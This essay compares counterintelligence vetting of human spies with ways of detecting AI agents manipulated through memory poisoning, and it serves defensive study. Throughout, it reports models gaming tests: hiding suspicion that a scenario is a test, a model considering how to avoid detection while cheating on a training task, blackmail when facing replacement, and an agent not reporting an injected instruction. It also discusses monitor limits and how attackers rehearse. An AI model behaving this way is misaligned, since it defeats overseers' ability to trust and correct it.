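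When an AI agent behaves oddly, people will usually suspect an updated model, a badly worded instruction, a user's mistake or ordinary drift. These causes will often be the right ones, so a real attack can easily be mistaken for one of them. Spy hunters had the same weakness, but an agent's owner has a much better way to test each explanation. The CIA tried a few probes to see whether the KGB was reading its communications, got no response, and learned little. The owner of an AI agent can copy the agent, remove a suspicious entry from the copy's memory, and repeat the task several times. If the odd behaviour stops, that entry probably caused it. If it continues, the cause may be a second entry or something outside the memory.

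#### An insider who knew the checks

Ames was trained to catch spies and used that training to avoid detection. He kept each cash deposit under $10,000, the amount at which banks had to file a report. He also prepared a notarised letter describing his house as a gift from his mother-in-law, in case the CIA asked about it, but it never did. Hanssen searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address to find out whether anyone was investigating him. After breaking into his colleagues' computers, he grew nervous and reported the break-in himself, claiming he had done it to demonstrate a security flaw.

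Montes knew when she applied that the DIA, unlike the CIA, did not give applicants a polygraph test. She assumed that the agency monitored its computers, so she searched only for subjects she could justify. In 1992 she used her legal right to request her own security file, photographed the investigators' reports and passed them to the Cubans. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General thinks the warnings about monitoring may have deterred her from copying files. They did not stop her from spying, because she could do it within her normal duties.

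This weakness takes a different form in a manipulated AI agent. The building firm's agent conceals nothing, so it is the outside attacker who needs to know the firm's checks, and he may be able to learn them more easily than Hanssen did. Many firms use the same commercial assistants, so an attacker can buy one, practise on it in private, and send the real target only messages that got through. The attacker cannot rehearse against a check that the firm added itself and kept secret. But the firm loses that advantage if the agent can read its security settings and describe them to a correspondent who asks.

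A misaligned model is closer to Ames, since it might have its own reason to hide.

### Who would expose a manipulated agent?

A recruited spy works for a second organisation, which has no obvious counterpart in AI cases. That organisation keeps files, pays money and employs people who may change sides, and a defector can tell the defender something that no internal check has revealed. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who defected in August 1985, told the CIA about cables describing a former employee who had become a Soviet source, and the CIA worked out that this was Howard.

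Even so, defectors are unreliable protection. Ames was one of the three CIA officers who questioned Yurchenko, and he told the KGB everything Yurchenko said. In 1987 the CIA and FBI began trying to recruit Soviet officers who might know why they were losing sources. The effort had produced little when the FBI arrested Ames seven years later. Investigators spent more than a year on another defector's story about a spy from the 1970s before they judged it unreliable. Howard escaped to the Soviet Union two days after the FBI confronted him with Yurchenko's information.

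It is unclear who or what could expose a manipulated AI agent in this way. If a foreign intelligence service is behind the manipulation, one of its officers or files might still reach the defender. A lone fraudster has no colleagues who could defect, but police might seize the fraudster's computer, or another firm might recognise the same friendly supplier and raise the alarm. Attackers who reuse a method in public can also give themselves away. Microsoft, for example, found instructions that companies had hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. A slow campaign against a single firm may leave no such trace.

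The agent cannot supply the missing information by confessing. Ames could tell his interrogators whom he had met, what he had sold and why, because he had known all along. The building firm's agent has only its notes, which list an approved contact. Unless someone outside the firm speaks up, the firm has to find the deception in its own records, and it has to start looking without a defector like Yurchenko to warn it that there is anything to find.

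## Which checks assume a human mind?

Governments also try to judge in advance who is likely to betray them. In the United States, the officials who grant security clearances follow the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence, who holds the title of Security Executive Agent. Each of the 13 guidelines states a concern, then lists facts that may disqualify a person and facts that may excuse them. The document gives a reason for every concern but no figures on how well any of them predicts spying.

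The 13 guidelines fall roughly into five groups.

| What they measure | Guidelines | Why it matters in a person | Nearest thing in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Allegiance, foreign preference | Someone who puts another country first may act for it | Its instructions and the values it acquired in training |
| Foreign ties | Foreign influence, outside activities | Affection, obligation or a business interest gives an outsider a hold | Everyone who can send it text or write to its memory |
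| Money | Finances | Debt is a reason to sell secrets, and unexplained wealth may be the proceeds | None |
| Personal conduct | Candour, sexual behaviour, crime, handling of protected information, use of computers | Past lying and rule-breaking may continue, and guilty secrets invite blackmail | Its record in tests and activity logs |
| Stress and impairment | Alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions | Poor judgment and weak self-control | No direct match, though some models are too agreeable |

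Loyalty is hard to check even in people. The directive states that "there is no positive test for allegiance", so officials look for signs of disloyalty, such as support for sabotage. An owner can at least read an agent's instructions and test how the agent behaves when those instructions conflict with something else. Martin and Mercer also suggest treating where developers built an AI system as a rough equivalent of nationality. But the building firm's agent would rightly have passed a loyalty check, because it was trying to do what the firm wanted.

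The guideline on foreign influence fits the building firm much better, since it covers people whom an outsider might manipulate into helping. A foreign friend is a risk because people feel affection and obligation. An agent can be manipulated without either, but the firm can still check the inbox to see who is in a position to influence it, without relying on the agent to report its contacts. The guideline lets officials disregard foreign contact that is casual and infrequent, but that exception does not carry over to agents, because a single document was enough to plant a false record in most of the models that Pulipaka and colleagues attacked.

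Financial checks are used to find both causes of spying and traces of it, but an AI agent has no personal finances that could reveal either. If someone manipulates the agent into making payments, the money will appear in the firm's accounts and the attacker's. Auditing those payments therefore makes sense as a way to check what the agent did, but not why it might do it.

The conduct guidelines mix judgments about character with descriptions of acts. Officials take lying on a security form seriously because it suggests that the person will lie about other things, an inference that depends on a stable character. An owner could apply the guideline on protected information to an AI agent almost word for word, because it mostly describes acts, such as storing files in an unauthorised place or viewing material one doesn't need, and covers negligence as well as intent.

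Checks for alcohol and drug use have no equivalent for an AI agent, and psychological assessment has only a weak one. Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are linked to a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour in people, but that research on the personality of language models is patchy. They also cite evidence that models trained to follow instructions tend to be easier to manipulate, so eagerness to please may be the most useful trait to test.

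Even when a guideline applies to AI agents, the excuses it allows may not. A person who associated with criminals unwittingly, and has stopped, may keep a security clearance. This works for people because a loyal employee who learns the truth will normally remember it and behave differently. But Xu and colleagues found that an instruction stored in an agent can outlast a correction. An agent that did something wrong unwittingly may therefore do it again, even after being corrected.

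### What a polygraph measures

The polygraph relies on the strongest assumptions about the person being examined. It records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. None of these is a measure of lying. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by scientists advising the US government, practitioners believe that lying causes fear of detection or some other arousal, which strengthens these bodily responses.

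People's bodies react differently, so the examiner compares one person's responses to different questions. A relevant question might be whether the employee has ever given classified information to an unauthorised person. A comparison question might be whether they have ever stolen something small from work, which many people would be tempted to deny. In theory, a spy reacts more strongly to the question about secrets than to the one about stealing, and an honest employee does not.

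In another method, the concealed information test, the examiner presents several possible details of a crime and looks for the strongest reaction to the true one. The examiner must already know the details of a particular event, so the method is no use for routine screening, where nobody knows whether anything has happened.

For a polygraph result to be right, the lie must cause a distinctive mental state, that state must change the body, the instrument must record the change, and the scoring must separate it from everything else that affects the heart and skin. An honest person who fears a false accusation can produce the same chart as a liar. The National Research Council discusses several explanations of why lying should affect the body. One is that the habit of telling the truth conflicts with the wish to deceive, and another is that people learn in childhood to associate lying with strong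 emotion. The Council found that nobody had investigated any of them in detail for polygraph testing.

A polygraph test also depends on what the person believes about it. Beforehand, the examiner may ask them to lie about something unimportant and then show them that the instrument detected the lie. The National Research Council notes that these demonstrations sometimes involve tricking the person.

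The National Research Council called the overall evidence on polygraph tests "scanty and scientifically weak". It estimated their accuracy from 57 studies, most of them of low quality and all concerning specific incidents, typically mock crimes. It concluded that the tests can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", provided the people tested have no training in beating them. Accuracy in security screening is almost certainly lower, because the questions are vaguer, and a determined spy may learn to control the responses being measured.

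### How many alarms are correct?

Even a fairly accurate test performs poorly when what it is meant to detect is rare. The National Research Council illustrates this with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports. The examiner can set the test either to catch most of the spies or to flag few innocent people.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
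|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The share of correct alarms follows from a short formula:

Share correct = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the population who really are spies. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of spies who fail the test, and *f* is the share of loyal employees who fail it. The top of the fraction counts correct alarms, and the bottom counts all alarms. At the sensitive setting, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16:

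0.001 × 0.8 / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.16) = 0.0008 / 0.1606 ≈ 0.005

So about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. For half the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, *f* would have to fall from 16% to about 0.08%, or one loyal employee in 1,250.

The same test is much more informative when investigators already have grounds for suspicion. The team looking for the CIA's traitor narrowed its search to 29 people. If exactly one of them was a spy, *p* was 1/29, and with the same values of *s* and *f*, about 15% of alarms would be correct. An alarm would still be a poor basis for accusing anyone. The test also missed Ames, who was on the list.

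The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, and that a failed test should at most prompt further investigation. Doctors can follow an unreliable screening test with a more accurate one, but the polygraph has no such follow-up. The Department of Energy later reduced its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The government has not abandoned polygraphs, though. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* index of policies includes a directive, revised in September 2020, on using them in clearance decisions.

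### The honest answer that is false

A security office can't use a polygraph on a language model. It might hope to get the same result by questioning the agent or by building a lie detector that works on its internal states, but even a perfect lie detector would fail on the building firm's agent.

A lie detector is meant to detect a difference between what someone believes and what they say. A spy who denies passing secrets knows the denial is false, and the investigator hopes that this will show. If the firm's manager asks the agent whether it has sent the price list to anyone unauthorised, it will check its notes, which wrongly list the stranger as an approved contact, and so answer no.

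If the agent is equally likely to set off the detector with or without a false memory, *s* equals *f*, and the two cancel out of the formula. The share of correct alarms is then *p*, so the manager learns nothing from an alarm.

Calling the agent "sincere" can mean only that its answer matches its records and that it has no second version to hide. The argument doesn't depend on the agent caring about truth, so it is compatible with Martin and Mercer's claim that language models are, strictly speaking, bullshitters rather than liars because they neither know nor care whether what they say is true. Agents don't always meet even this limited standard of sincerity. In one test, GPT-5.5 noticed an injected instruction but did not report it. An interview might have uncovered the instruction.

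People can also be wrong about whom they serve. In a false-flag recruitment, a case officer claims to represent a country or cause that the target will find more acceptable than the real one. This hides the real employer from the target, but the target still knows he has a guilty secret. Gregg Bergersen, who thought he was helping Taiwan, could have sincerely told an examiner that he was not working for China. But he knew he was breaking the law, and he would have had to lie if asked about giving restricted reports to outsiders.

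The closest human counterpart to the building firm's agent is an employee who sends a file to an impostor because the company directory lists the impostor as a client. Martin and Mercer would call this employee an unwitting insider. Like the agent, the employee isn't hiding anything, so investigators wouldn't use a polygraph to find the mistake. They would ask where the employee got the address, and then find out who put it in the directory.

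Interviews with an agent can work in the same way, as a source of leads rather than a test of honesty. "Who is on the approved list, and which employee approved each of them?" is a much better question than "Have you done anything wrong?", as long as someone then asks the employees. The agent's answer about who approved them may be false, especially if the planted record names an approver, but it gives the firm something to check.

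### Detecting an attack inside the model

Graves counts direct inspection of a model as the defender's advantage. That inspection starts from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. An activation probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a condition from those numbers.

Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes to tell clean documents from documents containing a memory-poisoning attack. For each document, they averaged the activations in a layer of the model, one of the successive stages that process the text. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen attack document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Across six models, the best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99. Training on 125 documents was enough to score above 0.95.

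A probe trained on one model does not work on another without adjustment, because each model arranges its internal numbers differently. Simply putting two models on a common scale gave scores of 0.48–0.54, no better than guessing. Rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's raised the scores to 0.74–0.85. Most of the drop from 0.93–0.99 came from the conditions of the transfer test rather than from moving the probe, since probes trained directly on the target model scored only 0.77–0.88 in that test.

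These scores are better than the polygraph's. The National Research Council's example assumes an accuracy of 0.90 on the same measure, and real screening is probably worse. But the base rate matters just as much here. Suppose a firm's agent reads 10,000 documents, one of them hostile, and the probe catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of clean documents, which is consistent with an AUROC of about 0.98. The firm would probably catch the one attack, but it would also get about 500 false alarms. These are far easier to deal with than 500 suspected employees, because nobody's career is at stake and the firm can have a copy of the agent read each document in isolation.

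The probe also detects something narrower than manipulation. Pulipaka and colleagues think the signal reflects how the model processes the attacker's instruction to store something. The stranger's letters to the building firm contained no such instruction, so these results don't show that a probe would have flagged them. The probe also reads the activations when the attack document arrives, but weeks later the agent retrieves only a short note, which has the same form as a genuine one.

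Detecting an attack also does not show that it worked. Pulipaka and colleagues measured each model's attention to the hostile text, meaning how much weight the model gave it. In every vulnerable model, successful attacks received more attention than failed ones. But GPT-OSS-20B gave the hostile text a fair amount of attention and stored none of it. Similarly, a security office may learn that a foreign officer approached an employee without learning how the employee responded.

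Probes also need access to activations, which companies selling closed models do not normally give their customers. The building firm would have to run an open model or rely on its supplier to do the checking.

### Turning internal states into text

Probes can only look for conditions they were trained to find. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more open-ended method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written explanation. Another copy, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair when the prediction is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

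Anthropic used the method to look for unspoken suspicions in its models. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the translations showed signs 16% of the time that it suspected a test, though it never said so. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. In real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data, it was below 1%. In runs of the blackmail test where Claude behaved well and voiced no suspicion, one translation read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

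If these translations are right, vetting models shares a weakness with vetting people, who may behave better when they know they are being assessed. Anthropic's figures do not show that suspecting a test changed what the models did, but they do make a good result on a staged test weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary work. The translations also indicated that Claude Mythos Preview was considering how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task, which suggests that models sometimes have something to hide.

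In another experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. A human or automated investigator would normally need the training data to work out the cause. Without that data, the auditor found the motive in 12–15% of attempts when it used the translations, compared with less than 3% when it used other tools.

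Anthropic's main warning is that the translations can be wrong. They sometimes mention details that are not in the text the model was reading, and false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and other evidence before relying on the translations. The method also takes too much computation to be practical for everything an office agent reads, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens, or word fragments, for every activation it translates.

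*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (2026) raises a more basic problem. Before the main training, the verbalizer learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. The researchers repeated the process on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but had Claude supply false guesses. This verbalizer made implausible claims 99.3% of the time, yet its reconstructions captured 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the ordinary version. Even in the ordinary version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

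Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 did considerably better, at 64% for claims about themes, 28% for people and things, and 24% for details. But its reconstructions were less accurate than the small model's, so accurate reconstruction is a poor guide to whether the explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence may contain enough information to pick out the right activation while misdescribing what that activation does.

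For a manipulated agent, the most relevant work is *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), which tests whether the translations can reveal that a hint misled a model, or that the model made something up without saying so. Their changes to the method improved the results, but prolonged training made some kinds of auditing worse. The building firm's problem is more like a misleading hint than a hidden motive. If a translation showed that the agent was relying on a stored note about the stranger rather than an employee's instruction, an investigator would know where to look. But an accurate translation might just as easily read "this is an approved contact", which the agent would have said anyway.

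### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an owner can read it without access to the model's activations. Martin and Mercer caution that the model produces these steps by the same statistical prediction as its answers, so they are not a literal record of how it reached a conclusion. They add that people's explanations of their own decisions have the same weakness, even when sincere. Graves warns that a model can perform in its written reasoning too, and that any monitoring channel is "only as good as the subject's inability to perform for it".

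Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In Anthropic's coding test, for example, the translations showed suspicions that the models had not put into words. A suspicious passage is stronger evidence that something is wrong, because a model has little apparent reason to invent one.

Written reasoning may be more useful against a false memory than against a dishonest model. The building firm's agent has no reason to hide its notes, so it might well write that it is including the stranger because the stranger is on the approved list. An investigator looking for signs of guilt would overlook that sentence, but one who asked how the stranger got onto the list would find the problem. However, models often leave out what influenced them, so the firm could not count on the agent to write that sentence.

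### Who is afraid of the consequences?

Some security checks are useful even if they seldom catch anyone. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably deterred some violations, discouraged some unsuitable applicants and prompted some confessions. These benefits come from people's belief in the test rather than its accuracy. The council also warned that officials who share that belief may relax other precautions.

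Deterrence works on a person who knows that an act is forbidden, thinks someone may find out, and cares about the punishment. Ana Montes memorised documents instead of copying them, possibly because she expected the DIA to monitor its computers. The building firm's agent didn't know that sending the price list was forbidden, because its notes described this as permitted, so it would have sent the list even if it strongly feared punishment.

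It is also unclear what punishment would mean. Martin and Mercer note that nobody has settled whether an AI system can be meaningfully accountable. An owner can switch off an agent or delete its memory, but other copies of the model will not learn from the example unless someone adds it to their instructions or training. A warning that the firm monitors everything might still make a misaligned model more cautious, which would be easy to test by running the same tasks with and without the warning. Threats could also backfire, because the prospect of replacement was one of the conditions under which models in Anthropic's experiment resorted to blackmail.

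Deterrence through fear has to target the attacker rather than the AI. Martin and Mercer propose persuading outsiders that any attempt to recruit or manipulate an AI insider will fail and become public. This might discourage a company with a reputation to protect from planting advertising in assistants' memories. It is less likely to deter a foreign intelligence service beyond the reach of the police, or a fraudster using a false name.

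Bluffing is also harder than with a polygraph. Few employees can practise on a polygraph before their examination, so many have to trust what they are told about its abilities, but an attacker can rehearse on the same commercial assistant that the firm uses.

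## Does repeated vetting work for AI agents?

A check that misses a spy this year may catch the same spy later, so governments repeat their checks. Until recently the US government did this on a fixed schedule, called periodic reinvestigation. FEDmanager's *Continuous Vetting For All DOD Security Clearance Holders In New DCSA Program* gives the interval as five years for Top Secret clearances and ten for Secret ones. The owner of an AI agent could test it every night, but how much more that would catch than testing it every five years depends on why the test misses things.

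### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

Under the fixed schedule, someone who ran up gambling debts a month after passing a reinvestigation might keep a Secret clearance for almost ten years before anyone looked again. Agencies also fell behind. In April 2018 the backlog of vetting cases stood at about 725,000, according to *Federal Workforce* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* cites a 2017 document that put the Top Secret interval at six years because of the backlog.

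In 2018 the government began a reform to replace reinvestigation with continuous vetting. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most federal background investigations. Its director at the time, William Lietzau, said problems that "may have taken years to discover previously" would now be found in real time, according to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*.

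Under the new system, software keeps searching records about a person. When it finds something of concern, such as criminal activity, it raises an alert that prompts an investigation. According to the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, the records come from government and commercial sources and include an FBI criminal database. For clearance holders, they also include credit and other financial data. Biometric Update's *DCSA rolls out continuous vetting for non sensitive federal workforce* reported that in September 2024 DCSA was not yet checking this financial data for staff in less sensitive jobs.

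DCSA retired the periodic reinvestigation at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. By then agencies had almost stopped ordering them, scheduling 7,716 in January–March 2025 but only 73 in April–June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The presidential order that requires reinvestigations is still in force, but Jones explains that enrolment in continuous vetting now counts as compliance.

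Vetting still has one fixed interval. Contractors' employees must update a long questionnaire about themselves every five years, whatever their clearance level, according to *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026). DCSA says this keeps the information behind its automated checks current and makes people easier for investigators to find.

### What continuous vetting finds

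By April–June 2026, agencies had enrolled 78% of everyone they vet. Staff in national security positions had all been enrolled since at least 2023, but only 54% of those in "public trust" positions were. Someone who abused a public trust position could damage confidence in the government, but not national security. The Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting Quarterly Progress Update, FY23 Q4* (2023) set a target of March 2026 for enrolling everyone, but the target is now September 2028.

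Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025. An alert counts as new if no one, including the employee, had already reported the matter. At that rate, an organisation with 1,000 enrolled employees would get about 45 new alerts a year.

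The share of all alerts that are new is harder to determine. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* separates new alerts from known ones on a bar chart but prints no figures. Jones measured the bars and estimated about 125,000 new alerts in July–September 2025 and roughly 50,000 in each of the next two quarters, a drop the council doesn't explain.

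Agencies now find problems more easily than they resolve them. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026) reports that alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in the 2023 fiscal year to more than 100,000 in April–June 2025, partly because agencies had enrolled more people. The number of DCSA alerts awaiting a follow-up investigation tripled in one quarter of 2026, from 9,000 to 27,000. In *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026), a contractors' representative complained that unresolved alerts were keeping some employees out of new jobs. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter, took an average of 13 days to review them, and rated 92% low-risk and 2% high-risk. Its total is several times the government-wide figure, so the department must count alerts differently.

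GAO's most serious criticism is that the government doesn't know how well continuous vetting works. In 2021, GAO found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had not assessed the programme's performance. GAO later checked seven agencies' continuous-vetting data for April–June 2024 and found that 86% of it was inaccurate or incomplete. DCSA's director also confirmed to GAO that the agency was not yet vetting all the public-trust staff it listed as enrolled. Czyz, a GAO director, told Congress in February 2026 that continuous vetting still ran on old computer systems. Their replacement was due in 2019 and still has no reliable schedule.

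Agencies are more positive. At least 31 of the 45 that GAO surveyed said enrolling their national security staff in automated checks had helped, for instance by reducing risk or saving money. But in mid-2026 the council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor".

None of these figures is a count of spies. Alerts about arrests or unpaid debts are useful, but their number is weak evidence of how many spies the system would find. Searches of credit and criminal records, however frequent, would probably have found nothing on Ana Montes, who spied without pay.

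### How long does a turned insider go unnoticed?

A simple formula shows why frequent checks are attractive. Suppose an organisation runs a check at regular intervals of length *T*, and each check catches a turned insider with probability *d*, whatever happened at earlier checks. An insider who turns at a random moment will wait *T*/2 on average for the next check. Catching the insider takes 1/*d* checks on average, so after that first check there are on average 1/*d* − 1 further intervals to wait:

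Mean delay = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

If *d* is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. An insider then goes undetected for an average of 22.5 years with checks every five years, or 4.5 days with daily checks.

| Chance that one check succeeds | Every 10 years | Every 5 years | Every month | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45 years | 22.5 years | 4.5 months | 4.5 days |
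| 0.5 | 15 years | 7.5 years | 1.5 months | 1.5 days |
| 0.9 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years | 0.6 months | 0.6 days |

The bottom row is close to an official estimate. According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA thinks continuous vetting identifies problem behaviour three years earlier in high-risk positions (including those with Top Secret clearances) and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones (including those with Secret clearances). The council doesn't explain how DCSA reached those numbers, but they make sense for arrests and debts, which a reinvestigation would usually find. Spying is much harder to find. Montes passed two reinvestigations while working for Cuba.

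According to the formula, frequent testing can more than make up for a poor test. A daily check that misses four out of five insiders catches them about 250 times faster than a check every five years that misses one in ten.

### When repetition adds little

That comparison overstates the benefit of frequent testing because it assumes that each check has an independent chance of detecting a problem. A repeated check often fails for the same reason each time. For example, if a search of credit records can't expose Montes, running it again the next day won't help.

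Suppose 60 of 100 turned insiders leave no trace of the kind a certain check looks for, and the check has a 50% chance per round of catching each of the other 40. The first round catches about 20 people, the same number as if *d* were 0.2 for everyone. With a uniform *d* of 0.2, only about 11 would remain undetected after ten rounds. Here, about 60 remain, and more rounds of the same check would not catch them.

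More generally, let *h* be the share of insiders whom the check can never catch and *q* the chance of catching each of the others in one round. The share still undetected after *n* rounds is:

h + (1 − h)(1 − q)ⁿ

As *n* grows, this falls towards *h* and no further. The mean delay has no finite value, because some insiders are never caught.

If a round of checks catches 20 of 100 traitors, that result alone cannot show whether each traitor has the same chance of being caught every time or whether the checks can never catch 60 of them. A second round on the remaining 80 can distinguish the two cases, because it should catch about 16 people in the first case but only about 10 in the second. No intelligence service could run this experiment, because it would need a hundred known traitors. But the owner of an AI agent could put harmless false records into a hundred copies of the agent, test them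 all several times, and see whether the test keeps missing the same ones.

Repeated vetting would probably miss many of the same compromised agents that the first round missed. *MemoryDojo* found that when a planted record failed to influence an agent once, it tended to fail again, so an agent that passes a test today is likely to pass the same test tomorrow. The record may still do harm in a task that the test doesn't include.

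Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A daily test that wrongly flags a sound agent 5% of the time would do so about 18 times a year, and someone would have to investigate each one. If the same harmless record causes all 18, the owner can deal with them together.

### Testing the whole agent

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the US government should extend continuous vetting to AI and treat a model's reliability as "a continuously validated operational condition", rather than judging it once, when an agency buys or deploys the model. This is only a proposal so far. They recommend testing models under hostile conditions in the setting where they will work, then monitoring them and adding controls in case the tests miss something. An agency would also decide in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access.

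Such a programme could easily test only the base model, without the agent's notes. If an owner repeats last year's tests on a fresh copy of the model, the results will be the same apart from chance, because the weights have not changed. At the building firm, the only change was an entry in the agent's notes. A test of the base model cannot find that entry, so *d* is zero and testing more often doesn't help.

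The owner therefore has to test the model, memory, tools and permissions together. Memory attacks succeeded far more often on HERMES than on OpenClaw, although both agent systems ran on the same model. Permissions determine how much harm a false record can do. An agent that can read mail but not send it might have the stranger on its approved contacts list for years without leaking a price list.

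The test should use a copy of the agent, cut off from the outside world and given dummy versions of its tools. Otherwise the agent might actually send the price list to the stranger during the test. The test might also leave invented customers and payments in the working agent's memory, where the agent could later mistake them for real ones.

### The same test with and without memory

AI agents can be copied, which allows a comparison that is impossible when vetting people. The CIA, for example, could not compare Aldrich Ames with a version of him who had never dealt with the Soviet embassy. An agent's owner can make two copies of it, empty the memory of one, and give both the same tasks many times. The copies are otherwise identical, so a consistent difference in behaviour must come from the memory.

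Researchers already use similar comparisons to study attacks. Xu and colleagues, for example, compared the effect of a stored instruction with that of harmless stored records. But they had planted the instruction themselves and knew which behaviour to watch, whereas an owner looking for an unknown record knows neither what was planted nor which behaviour it affects.

Useful memories also change behaviour. Without its memory, the building firm's agent would not know whom to send the price list to, so the two copies would behave differently even if every memory were genuine. The owner should focus on differences that could cause harm, such as who receives files or payments, and ask whether an employee authorised them. In this case, the copy with its memory intact would send the list to the stranger, and nobody at the firm could explain why.

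The choice of tasks probably matters more than the number of runs. In the experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 acted on most of its false records when the task was related to the planted subject, but on hardly any when it wasn't. A nightly test about delivery dates could therefore miss a false record about price lists for years. Since the owner doesn't know what an attacker might have planted, replaying the agent's recent tasks from its logs is a sensible place to start. Rare tasks that could do serious damage, such as changing a supplier's bank details, need separate tests.

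Even on the right task, a record may take effect only occasionally. If it does so in 5% of independent runs, the chance of seeing the effect at least once is 64% in 20 runs and 95% in 60 runs.

Once the owner has found a suspicious difference, they need to find the memory entry that caused it. One way is to give a copy of the agent half of the memory, see whether the behaviour persists, and keep halving whichever half contains the entry. If a single entry among 1,000 is responsible, about ten rounds will find it, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each round needs enough runs to tell a real effect from chance.

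The search gets harder when several entries have the same effect, as often happened in *MemoryDojo* after an agent had acted on a planted record. Both halves may then produce the behaviour, so the owner has to search both. Deleting entries one at a time would be misleading, because the others would keep the behaviour going. If some records do harm only in combination and the split separates them, both copies behave well, and the owner may wrongly conclude that the first result was a fluke.

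### When to test again

American vetting combines scheduled reviews and automated searches with checks prompted by specific events. For example, a move to a more sensitive job can require a deeper investigation. An AI agent's owner could likewise repeat the full test after any change that might make an old result unreliable.

- **A model update.** The new model inherits the old one's memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored false instructions about actions, but it often tried to follow those that researchers put into its memory themselves. A firm that switched to it from a less cautious model could bring along records that Sonnet would have refused to write.
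- **New access.** A false entry about a supplier may be harmless while an agent only answers mail, and expensive once the agent can pay invoices.
- **A new source of input.** Connecting the agent to a shared folder, a website or another company's agent gives more outsiders a way to influence what it stores.

None of these would have prompted a test at the building firm. The stranger wrote to an inbox the agent had always read, and neither the model nor its access had changed. An agent's memory changes during ordinary work, so certain new entries should also trigger a test, especially any that mark an outsider as approved. The owner would still need regular tests to catch changes that the triggers miss.

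A good test result is less reassuring if the model can recognise tests, as some of Anthropic's models appear to. The problem is worst with a misaligned model, which might behave well whenever it suspects a test. It could pass a nightly test every time, leaving the owner with a long series of good results that were all unreliable for the same reason.

A manipulated agent has no reason to fake its behaviour for the tester. But if it suspects a test, it may become more cautious about everything. Both copies might then refuse to send any files, so the comparison would show no difference. Replaying real tasks should make the test harder to recognise. The owner can also plant a false record in a copy and run the test on that copy. If the test doesn't detect the planted record, a clean result for the working agent is very weak evidence that it hasn't been manipulated.

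## Can monitoring reveal a slow change in behaviour?

Monitoring shows how a working AI agent handles its real tasks, including those nobody thought to test, while a test shows how a copy of the agent handles selected tasks. Governments already monitor staff with security clearances in this way, and their programmes are the obvious model for monitoring agents.

### What insider-threat programmes watch

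In the United States, the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012), a presidential memorandum issued that November, set out what departments and agencies must include in their insider threat programmes. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021) summarises the requirements on one page. An agency must name a senior official, train the programme's staff, give them information from across the agency, monitor activity on classified networks, analyse all the information centrally, and teach cleared employees about insider threats and how to report them.

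The rule on networks, as GAO reprints it, calls for the technical capability to monitor users on every classified network. Cleared employees sign an agreement accepting the monitoring, and an on-screen banner reminds them of it. The agreement and banner work by deterrence, so they won't stop an AI agent that believes its actions are permitted. Logs are as useful for monitoring an agent as for monitoring a person, provided the agent has its own account. If it works under an employee's login, its actions are recorded as the employee's.

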